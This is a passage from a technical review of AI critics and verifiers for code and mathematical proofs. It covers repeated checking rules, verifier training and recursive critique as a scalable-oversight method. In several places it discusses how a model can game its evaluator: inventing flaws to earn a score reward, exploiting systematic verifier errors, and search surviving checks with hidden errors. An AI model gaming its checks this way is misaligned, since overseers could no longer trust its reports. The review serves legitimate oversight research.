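| Known issues found | 132 | 289 |
| Other issues raised | 651 | 1,401 |

The totals are calculated from the published rates. The search more than doubled the number of real issues found, but it added nearly five false positives for each one. Precision stayed about the same, so a developer would still have to read about six comments to find one that matched a known issue. Precision would have fallen in the simple model of independent checks, and it may not have fallen here because the merging step removed duplicates and some weak comments.

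Some of the unmatched comments may describe real problems that the human reviewers overlooked. The researchers examined 100 false positives from another model, all about how the code functions. They attributed 48% to a failure to understand the surrounding code, 17% to excessive suspicion of large changes and 16% to vague feedback. Most of the sampled comments therefore seem to have been poor.

Search was still cost-effective by the benchmark's F1 measure. Five merged reviews from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than one review from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 63% of the cost. After five reviews, the gains became smaller while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of reviews.

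OpenAI's later code reviewer relies more on information than on repeated sampling. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and let it run code. With this access, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change, and dedicated training improved the results further. This fits the *SWR-Bench* sample, in which missing context caused nearly half of the false positives. But in *SWR-Bench*, a reviewer that could explore the code was no more accurate on average than one that read only the change and its description.

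Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation their reviewer could use. Even with a small budget, the reviewer found a large share of known severe issues, and more computation mostly reduced false alarms. Giving a reviewer more computation differs from sampling more critiques, because the reviewer can use it to check its own objections. The test included only issues that people had already confirmed, so it could not show whether a larger budget also helped the reviewer find new ones.

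### Training critics on the results of tests

CriticGPT learned from human opinions of critiques. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic on test results instead. The critic comments on a program, a second model revises the program, and the critic gets a reward if the revision passes all its tests. If the critic reports a flaw that doesn't exist and the second model breaks a correct program while trying to fix it, the critic gets no reward.

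Training had two stages. First, a model wrote critiques with hints from test results, and the critic learned to produce similar critiques without the hints. Reinforcement learning came second. On hard competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder writing and revising the programs, the results were:

| Feedback on the program | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
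| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder's own critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

All percentages are shares of all programs. The first stage increased repairs, but it increased damage by nearly as much. Reinforcement learning then increased repairs and reduced damage, so a critic can learn to raise more objections that help and fewer that harm. With further rounds, repairs kept increasing while damage stayed the same. The critic examined a new version of the program in each of those rounds, so this is a search over revisions, not over critiques of one answer.

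The reward measures how useful a critique is to a second model that revises the code, which only partly depends on whether the critique is true. A vague comment gets the full reward if it happens to prompt a successful rewrite, and a false comment doesn't lower the reward if the second model ignores it. Either comment could mislead a person who relies on the critique to judge a program.

Other training methods balance missed flaws against false alarms differently. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier to predict whether a coding agent's work passes its tests, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The verifier maximizes its expected reward by flagging work that is more likely than not to fail. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a model a reward of 0.3 for calling a program correct, whether or not it is, a reward of r for a valid counterexample to a faulty program,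 and nothing otherwise. Objecting therefore earns more on average only if the model's chance of producing a valid counterexample exceeds 0.3/r, which is 30% for r = 1 and 60% for r = 0.5.

These methods depend on having good tests. *ExecuCritic* (2026) reports no sign that its critic learned to exploit the reward, and suggests that actual test results kept it from doing so. But the method needs tests for every training problem, which rules out tasks such as writing documentation. For code reviews, *Sphinx* (2026) uses a checklist of points that a good review should cover, and reports up to 40% better coverage than other models. A critic can also help without reinforcement learning. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critics trained on example critiques and on preferences between critiques raised the success rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16 percentage points.

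### Which balance trains a better policy

If errors in the evaluator's verdicts are random, a simple formula suggests an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that, when training compares several answers to the same request, such errors multiply the strength of the training signal by

J = hit rate − false-alarm rate

In the earlier invented example, each check catches 30% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. J is 25 percentage points with one check, 60 with eight and 19 with 32. Eight checks give the strongest signal of the three, even though fewer than half of the answers they flag are flawed. By this measure, the best amount of search for training can be more than a programmer reading the comments would tolerate.

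Some of a critic's errors are systematic, though. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the same danger in test suites, where a wrong program that passes once will pass and be rewarded every time. A search that lowers the average error rate may therefore help little if the same systematic errors remain.

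Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared both kinds of error while training Qwen3 8B to write short programs. In one experiment, they randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With 20% of the groups reversed, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with error-free tests, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of almost three points.

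Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with AI judges. Training with a larger judge worked almost as well as training with real tests, with best scores of 0.871 and 0.900 respectively. With a smaller judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's own ratings kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge's approvals were less reliable. This suggests that missed flaws caused the worse results, but Plesner and colleagues warn against that conclusion because each judge rated the work of a different policy and there was only one training run per judge.

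Their attempt to vary the two error rates separately could not settle the matter either. One random draw decided whether to turn all the failures in a group of answers into passes, and another decided whether to turn all the passes into failures. If only one of these happened, every answer received the same reward and the policy learned nothing from the group. Because of this design, swapping the two error rates made no difference.

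*OS-Themis* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, argues from a simplified model that an evaluator should accept a few more false alarms if this prevents a larger number of wrong approvals. Trębacz and colleagues make the same choice for the automated checks they use in training. But *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found in training experiments that both errors can be harmful. When the training data included programming problems whose weak tests let wrong programs pass, accuracy on the test set dropped suddenly partway through training. Faulty tests that rejected correct programs also did harm, possibly by teaching the model to abandon sound methods.

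These studies vary the errors of tests and automated judges, but the open question about CriticGPT is about people who label answers with a critic's help. None of the studies runs one critic at several points on its curve, collects human labels at each point, and trains a separate policy on each set of labels.

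## Rejecting a proof when any of several checks finds an error

Mathematical proofs allow a cleaner test of repeated checking than code reviews do, because one wrong step makes a proof invalid. Researchers who have had models check the same proof many times disagree about whether this helps, mostly because they combine the checks into one verdict in different ways.

### Voting on an error or acting on it

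With majority voting, the evaluator rejects a proof only if more than half of the checks report an error. Under the pessimistic rule, a single report is enough. The difference matters most for errors that a model rarely notices. Suppose that half of all flawed proofs contain an obvious error, which each check notices 80% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle error, which each check notices 20% of the time. Each check also wrongly flags 5% of sound proofs. If nine checks are independent, the two rules give these results:

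| Share of proofs rejected | One check | Majority of nine | Any of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an obvious error | 80% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Proofs with a subtle error | 20% | 2% | 87% |
| All flawed proofs | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Sound proofs | 5% | Under 0.01% | 37% |

On average, fewer than two of the nine checks find a subtle error, so a majority vote nearly always accepts the proof. In this example, voting catches more obvious errors but misses equally many more subtle ones, so the overall detection rate stays at 50%. The pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any check finds an error, raises the rate to 93% but also rejects 37% of sound proofs. The rule is useful only if the model rarely reports errors in sound proofs, or if its false reports are concentrated in the same few proofs.

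*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with the pessimistic rule on 300 proofs. Adding checks hardly changed the results with majority voting but steadily improved them with the pessimistic rule. The researchers argue that a single reading of a proof is unlikely to catch an error, but that a model that does report one usually gives sound reasons.

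### Checking smaller and smaller parts

The 300 proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, a set of solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). People had graded each solution out of 7, and Huang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if it had full marks. They tested three ways to produce the repeated checks:

- **Simple:** the model reads the whole proof *n* times.
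- **Vertical:** a program splits the proof into chunks of at most *k* lines, and the model checks each chunk once. It sees the whole proof for context but has to judge only its chunk.
- **Progressive:** the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops after any round in which it finds an error. A minimum chunk size keeps the pieces from becoming too small.

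With *n* rounds, the progressive method makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

checks. The main experiments used three rounds, so each proof received at most seven checks. Obvious errors tend to end the process early, and the extra effort goes to proofs that passed the first reading.

Huang and colleagues call a correct proof "positive". Their true negative rate is therefore the hit rate as defined earlier, and their "false negatives" are false alarms. Their main score, balanced F1, combines the hit rate H with the share A of sound proofs that the evaluator accepts:

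balanced F1 = 2HA / (H + A)

An evaluator that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything. With GPT-5-mini as the checker, the results on the 300 proofs were:

| Result | One check | Progressive, up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (flawed proofs rejected) | About 67.5% | 84.2% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

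The first hit rate is calculated from the balanced F1. The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which measures the strength of the training signal when errors are random, rose from about 60 percentage points to 70. But precision fell. These rates imply a drop from 90% to 85% if half of the proofs are flawed, and from 49% to 40% if only one in ten is.

Seven independent checks, each as reliable as the first, would have caught nearly every flawed proof and rejected 43% of the sound ones. The actual increases in both rejection rates were much smaller. This suggests that the checks tend to succeed and fail on the same proofs, although checking one chunk may also differ from checking the whole proof. Part of the gain may come from greater strictness. A single check accepted a far larger share of sound proofs than it rejected of flawed ones, and balanced F1 rewards any change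 that brings these two rates closer together. A stricter prompt might have produced some of this gain with one check.

Splitting the proof greatly reduced the tokens needed for repeated checking. The progressive method used about 2.4 times as many tokens as a single check, with input tokens weighted by their lower price. Twelve full readings used 12 times as many as a single check and scored slightly higher, at 0.87. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, balanced F1 rose from 0.52 with one check to 0.77 with twelve readings and 0.79 with the progressive method, which again used far fewer tokens than twelve readings. These savings matter for systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which checks each candidate proof 64 times. The vertical method also improved with smaller chunks, but its performance varied more across datasets, and it checked proofs with obvious errors as extensively as the rest.

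The models that Huang and colleagues tested accepted sound proofs at similar rates, but their hit rates differed widely. Weaker models gained more from the progressive method but also rejected more of the proofs labeled correct.

### False alarms that were real errors

The false-alarm rate depends on the dataset's labels, and some labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues read a sample of proofs that the graders had given full marks but the progressive method had rejected. They judged whether each objection described a critical error, described a minor error that the writer could easily fix, or was nonsense. They counted a gap in the argument as critical if it was hard to fill.

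| Checking model | Cases reviewed | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Only 2 of GPT-5's 20 supposed false alarms were nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The stronger models in this sample therefore usually had sound reasons for reporting an error, but the weak one did not. Most of the proofs that Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared to reject wrongly under repeated checking were in fact sound.

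Wrong labels also keep the benchmark from measuring very low false-alarm rates, which evaluators that search widely need. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, GPT-5-mini's progressive checks rejected 15.0% of the proofs labeled correct. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, half of the rejected proofs contained a critical error, which is about 7.5% of all the proofs labeled correct. A perfect evaluator would reject these too, so its measured false-alarm rate would be at least 7.5%. After removing these proofs, GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate would be about 8% if objections to minor errors count as false alarms, and about 3% if only nonsensical objections do.

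One weakness of the review is that the researchers who developed the method judged its objections themselves. They also reviewed only 10 or 20 cases per model, all of them rejected proofs, so they would have missed any flawed proofs that both the graders and the model accepted. The benchmark counts those as correct acceptances, although they are misses. Correcting all the labels could therefore lower the measured hit rate as well as the false-alarm rate.

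The labels may also be too strict for some proofs. The prompt told the model to accept a proof with only minor, easily fixed problems. The dataset's human graders may have taken a point off for such a problem, and Huang and colleagues counted any proof that scored below 7 as wrong. Accepting such a proof would then have counted as an error, even though the prompt called for it.

Because of the unreliable labels, the researchers also tested whether better checking leads to better solutions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote a proof for each of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, checked it and revised it until the checks passed. The researchers then graded the final proofs by hand:

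| Method | Score out of 42 | Weighted tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Twelve full readings per check | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive, up to 15 checks | 22 | 985,000 |

Nearly all of the gain came from two problems, so the result could easily change in another run. The score on Problem 5 was lower with either form of checking than without it. The researchers also ran each method three times on 12 harder problems from other competitions. Accuracy rose substantially over successive revisions, and the progressive method used fewer tokens. They also saw the system wrongly change some correct solutions, so a false alarm in this kind of loop can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

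### Why parallel checks seemed to fail on Hard2Verify

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about repeated checking. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labeling the solutions' 1,860 steps, with three rounds of review. They marked 780 steps as wrong, including every step that relied on an earlier mistake.

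Weak verifiers mostly failed by approving steps they should have rejected, and the weakest labeled nearly every step correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it only for a single input. The human experts noticed the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning it.

When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its balanced F1 for individual steps rose from 61.46 to 74.64 on a scale of 0 to 100. The score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.69 to 70.93. The researchers then tried to match the smaller model's gain by having it check each solution 32 times at low effort. They drew groups of 4 to 16 checks and gave each step the label that most checks in the group had chosen. Larger groups brought no meaningful improvement.

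The procedure they call best-of-N was a majority vote, with no scorer to choose the best check, so it can discard errors that only a few checks find. Pandit and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that checking a proof means working through its steps in order, so more time to think helps more than several rushed judgments.

Their experiment used a different combining rule from that of Huang and colleagues, and it scored individual steps instead of whole proofs. Neither experiment applied the pessimistic rule to individual steps, but *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) did so on the same benchmark.

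| Combining rule | Verdict on each step | Verdict on the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No meaningful gain (Pandit and colleagues) | Almost no change (Huang and colleagues) |
| Pessimistic rule | More errors found, lower precision (Barkallah and colleagues) | Higher balanced F1 (Huang and colleagues) |

Majority voting helped little at either level, while the pessimistic rule caught more errors at both, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the rule used to combine checks. Huang and colleagues also found gains from the pessimistic rule on *Hard2Verify* itself, so the choice of problems is not the reason. However, the experiments used different models. A direct test would apply the pessimistic rule to the 32 checks that Pandit and colleagues had already sampled for each solution.

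The pessimistic rule wrongly rejects whole proofs more often than single steps, because a solution has about nine steps and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each check has an independent 1% chance of flagging a sound step. The evaluator then rejects a sound nine-step proof 9% of the time if it reads the proof once, and 52% of the time if it reads it eight times, since eight readings give 72 chances for a false alarm. An error rate that looks very low for a single step can therefore be too high for judging a whole proof.

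Longer reasoning may also not be better than repeated checking, since Pandit and colleagues compared it only with voting. Huang and colleagues found that for GPT-5-mini, both simple and progressive repeated checks under the pessimistic rule improved performance more per token than longer reasoning did. Developers could also combine longer reasoning with repeated checks.

#### Requiring a verdict on every step

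In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues also tested a form of search that needs only one reading of a solution. They asked models to find the first wrong step, either directly or by labeling every step. Labeling every step raised GPT-5's balanced F1 on this task from 69.72 to 75.66, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.46 to 62.78. They suspect that it makes a model inspect each step more closely, much as constrained decoding made CriticGPT comment on more of the code. But Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.18 to 33.55, and results varied among the other models. Labeling every step seems to help mainly models that can already judge individual steps well.

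#### Who wrote the proof

The hit rate also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed the largest share of wrong steps when checking Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions. Iyengar similarly found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the tests more often.

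Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right when solving problems with the share it labeled correctly when checking its own work. The second share was higher on most problems, which they see as reason for some optimism that checking is easier than solving. But a model could match its solving score without finding any errors, because labeling every step as correct would make it right about every sound step.

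### Checking a proof one module at a time

Huang and colleagues divided proofs by length, so a chunk could begin or end in the middle of an argument. Barkallah and colleagues instead divide them by meaning, first having a model rewrite each proof into "pseudo-formal" modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof written in ordinary language. This format resembles the structure of proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, but it doesn't require translating the mathematics into code.

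The method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. Other calls to the model compare the rewrite with the original and ask for corrections if the meaning has changed.
2. The model checks each module separately. It assumes that the earlier results the module relies on are correct, but it must confirm that the module uses them properly.
3. A further call, the calibrator, compares the reported errors with the original proof. It decides which ones are real and where they occur.
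4. The whole process runs *k* times, and the pessimistic rule combines the results.

One example comes from a solution to an IMO problem about a set *S* of numbers. An early result shows that *S* cannot contain both a nonzero number *d* and its opposite −*d*. A later module uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. The early result does not rule out a set that contains 2 and −3, so the step is unjustified. In the rewritten proof, the early result appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the checker reported the error.

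Barkallah and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that splitting helps. Language models tend to perform worse when they have to read more text at once. Suppose every part of a module has a length of at most L, and modules are nested at most D levels deep. Each check then needs an amount of text at most proportional to

L(L + D + 1)

which does not depend on the number of modules. On *Hard2Verify*, the text for each check indeed did not grow with the length of the proof. The theorem applies only if the rewrite is faithful and its modules are short. If the rewrite silently repairs a gap, the checker has no error to find, and if it introduces a mistake, the checker may raise a false alarm.

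#### Results on competition proofs

Barkallah and colleagues treat an error as the "positive" case, while the other two studies do the opposite, so their recall is the hit rate and their "false positives" are false alarms. They used GPT-5.4 mini and compared their method with direct reading, in which the same model labels every step of the original solution in one call.

With eight runs under the pessimistic rule, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. If two methods find the same number of wrong steps, a reduction of that size would raise a precision of 70% to about 76%. The modular method had higher precision at every level of recall. For verdicts on whole proofs, its hit rate was much higher, but its precision was not consistently better.

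The 90% hit rate includes every later step that depends on a mistake, because the benchmark counts those steps as wrong too. A mistake near the start of a proof can therefore produce many hits, while missing a mistake near the end may lower the count by only one, so the share of original mistakes that the methods found may differ from 90%.

The modular method also uses much more computation per run. It splits a *Hard2Verify* proof into about ten modules, so one run takes over 20 model calls, whereas direct reading takes one. Extra direct readings alone would probably not close the gap in precision, although a more careful use of the same computation might. Under the pessimistic rule, more readings would raise recall only by flagging more steps, and precision tends to fall as runs accumulate.

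### Known errors in research papers

Research papers are a harder test because they are longer and less uniform than competition solutions. Barkallah and colleagues searched arXiv, a site where mathematicians post papers, for revisions in which the authors said they had corrected a theorem, lemma or proposition. They gave the uncorrected versions to the verifiers. The resulting benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, contains 100 papers with 109 known errors.

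With eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Both also reported several errors per paper that did not match a known one. The modular method found more of the known errors and reported fewer unmatched ones. In the first version of their study, which covered 35 papers with 40 known errors, Barkallah and colleagues found that it reported more than 20% fewer unmatched errors with eight runs.

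An unmatched objection may be correct, because the authors may not have found or disclosed every error in their papers. The measured precision is therefore a lower bound. Suppose a verifier finds 65 of the 109 known errors and raises three unmatched objections per paper. Its measured precision would be 18%, but if half of the unmatched objections were correct, its true precision would be 59%.

Recall is also uncertain, because an objection counts as a hit if it points to the right theorem or any passage in its proof, even if it gives the wrong reason. The verifiers may therefore have correctly identified fewer of the known errors than the hit rate suggests. On a sample of 35 papers, the modular method's advantage grew under a stricter rule that required the objection to name the same theorem or lemma. On a sample of the same size, the modular method also did better than direct reading with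 both a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4.

#### Proofs with referee reports

Barkallah and colleagues built FirstProofGradingBench to find out whether verifiers give the right reason for rejecting a proof. They drew on the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each AI-submitted proof. The researchers kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, of which 13 needed major revision and 3 were essentially flawless. An objection counts as a hit only if GPT-5.5 judges that it describes one of the 24 separate errors the referees identified.

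GPT-5.5 also served as the verifier, at high reasoning effort. It could search the web to check definitions and cited theorems, and it had instructions to look for counterexamples. The results with one run were:

| Result | Direct reading | Modular method |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate for errors | 54% | 66% |
| Precision for objections | 76% | 77% |
| Errors found, out of 24 | About 13 | About 16 |
| False objections, all 16 proofs | About 4 | About 5 |

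The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Both methods raised only about one false objection for every three or four proofs, far fewer than the several unmatched objections per paper on ArxivMathGradingBench. The stronger model and more complete labels probably both contributed. The referees may still have missed some errors, as the IMO graders did, and the modular method's advantage is only about three errors. The benchmark has only three flawless proofs, so it provides little evidence about how often a verifier would reject a sound proof.

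More runs helped much less here. The hit rate of direct reading barely changed, and that of the modular method rose only from 66% to 71%. The earlier model of shared blind spots predicts this if GPT-5.5 finds, on its first attempt, most of the errors it can recognize and keeps missing the others. In this experiment, the modular method also reused one rewrite for all its runs, so if the rewrite had hidden an error, every run would have started from the same faulty version.

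### What splitting a proof achieves by itself

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered on *Hard2Verify*. Removing the comparison between the rewrite and the original made the results only slightly worse. Giving the model the whole rewritten proof in a single call, with no separate check of each module, still worked better than having it read the original directly, so the clearer format helped by itself.

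Simply splitting the original proof into steps did not help. In one variant, the model received the full solution but judged only one step per call. It flagged fewer steps and needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the hit rate of one direct-reading call. Results were even worse when each call showed only the problem and a single step, partly because the model could not tell whether the step relied on an earlier error.

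This seems to conflict with the success of Huang and colleagues' progressive method, which also asks the model to judge one part at a time. The results may differ because the studies used different baselines. Huang and colleagues' single check asked for one verdict on the whole proof, so the model could skim over some steps. Direct reading in the other study already required a verdict on every step, which left less room for splitting the proof to help. The progressive method also adds the smaller checks to the whole-proof check, whereas this variant replaced it.

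Without the calibrator, treating every error reported by the module checks as real gave worse results than direct reading. But the calibrator not only rejects false objections; it also regrades every step of the original solution and can add errors that the module checks missed. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the calibrator's benefit comes from rejecting false objections.

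## Checking critiques before anyone acts on them

Barkallah and colleagues' calibrator is one form of validator. As the earlier worked example showed, a wider search helps only if the validator removes spurious flaws about as fast as the search adds them. Researchers have trained models to validate critiques of mathematical proofs. In software, people still do much of this validation when they read AI-written code reviews and reports of security flaws.

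### Rewarding a verifier for naming real flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary language and checks them. Earlier training methods rewarded a model for reaching the right final answer, even if its reasoning was wrong. Those methods also don't work for the many theorems that have no final answer to check.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. They then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give its own score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

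R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not depend on the problems the verifier lists. A verifier that can recognize a weak proof by its general character may invent an error to justify a low score and still receive the full reward if the score is right.

To prevent this, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses. They judged whether the claimed problems existed and whether those problems justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied its grade into the verifier's reward:

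reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a proof with a fatal error, and a meta-verifier that grades correctly, the change works like this:

| The verifier's analysis | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal error and gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fatal error and gives 0 | 1 | 0 |
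| Names only a real but minor error and gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing and gives 1 | 0 | 0 |

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high grades from it, so part of the gain could come from false claims that the meta-verifier accepts. Grades from experts would settle this, but Shao and colleagues report none for the comparison.

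The average does not measure the share of claimed flaws that are spurious, because it includes sound proofs, where a good analysis has no flaw to name. It is also a poor measure of missed flaws, because an analysis that names one fatal error and overlooks two others can still justify a score of 0.

The researchers next trained a proof writer, using the verifier's score as its reward. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they also rewarded the writer for assessing its own work accurately:

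reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is again the accuracy of the predicted score multiplied by the meta-verification grade. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the writer accurately describes its errors. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label its proofs. The researchers first gave the experts several analyses of each proof to speed up the work. They then automated the labeling, on the grounds that reviewing a claimed problem is easier than finding one and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. The procedure is as follows:

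1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model makes m meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof gets the label 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

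Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Five analyses find no problems, two report a small gap and give 0.5, and one reports a fatal error and gives 0. Only one analysis supports the lowest score, so the proof gets no automatic label, even if the checks confirm both reports of the gap.

The rates from the earlier validator example (30% and 5% for raising true and false critiques, 90% and 10% for passing them) show what the procedure can achieve. A majority of three independent meta-checks passes 97.2% of true critiques and 2.8% of false ones. If all critiques of a proof come with the same score, the results for n = 8, m = 3 and k = 2 are:

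| Outcome | Flawed proofs | Sound proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled flawed | 73% | Under 0.01% |
| Discarded or sent to experts | 21% | 1% |
| Labeled sound | 6% | 99% |

In this example, false alarms almost disappear, and the main drawback is that the procedure cannot label a fifth of flawed proofs. But false alarms might cluster. If most analyses of one sound proof in sixteen contain the same objection, and the meta-checks always accept it, about 6% of sound proofs get a false label. Raising m or k modestly would not help.

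Verification and meta-verification may share mistakes, because Shao and colleagues trained one model to do both. The procedure also labels 6% of flawed proofs as sound. Training on those labels rewards the verifier for approving errors it missed, so it could keep missing the same kinds of error in later rounds.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced all human labeling. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they don't give the rate of agreement or the values of n, m and k. The procedure was good enough to train a strong model, though its error rates are unknown.

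### The contest search and what experts checked

For the hardest problems, the researchers ran a large search in which the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 in total. In every round, the system kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with a preference for those that reported problems. The model then wrote one revised proof for each pair, or 512 per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

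The stopping rule is the pessimistic rule with 64 checks, so even a low rate of false alarms can block most sound proofs. If each check wrongly flagged a sound proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 4% of sound proofs would pass all 64. At a rate of 0.5%, 73% would pass. As described, the search runs no separate meta-verification, so it depends on a verifier that training has already taught to raise few false objections.

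The rule is also less strict about subtle errors than it looks. An error that each check has a 5% chance of noticing survives 64 independent checks about 4% of the time, so if all 512 proofs in a round contained such an error, about 19 would pass. An error with a 1% chance of detection per check would survive more than half the time. Searching over many proofs can therefore select ones whose errors the verifier misses, as sceptics about evaluator search expect.

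Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each contest problem:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last | 98.3% |

The first two results reach the gold-medal standard. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90. Experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model did better than Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half.

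Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, while the model typically identified the genuine errors in its proofs of the others. This is the most useful result for judging the validator, and it is good evidence that checking at this scale can work against a strong search for proofs. But it covers only 20 fully solved problems. If one accepted proof in ten were wrong, all 20 would still be correct 12% of the time. The experts read only the best proofs, so nobody measured how many sound proofs the checks rejected.

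Some of the paper's other results are weaker evidence because the verifier supplied the grades. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest, it rated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy that verifier. In another test, the researchers ran 32 separate chains of revision for each problem, and the model picked the proof it scored highest. The verifier rated these choices well above the average. This shows that the model and the verifier agree, but both could be wrong about the same proof.

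### Whether a critique of a critique is easier still

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging that judgment might be easier still. People could then oversee very capable systems by moving up enough levels. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They compare this kind of oversight to a manager reviewing subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

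In their method, two people, or one model in two separate attempts, answer a question and explain their reasoning. A first-level critic reads both responses, a second-level critic reads the responses and two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic reads everything below it. Each critic must give its own answer to the question, which is a broader task than deciding whether one claimed flaw is real.

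Thirty-two participants with bachelor's degrees first did this without AI, on five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. Accuracy rose at every level, and in four of the five tests the second-level critics needed less time than the first-level ones. But a second-level answer draws on the work of five people, so Wen and colleagues also compared it with a vote among first-level critiques that took about the same total effort.

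| Test | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Vote among first-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

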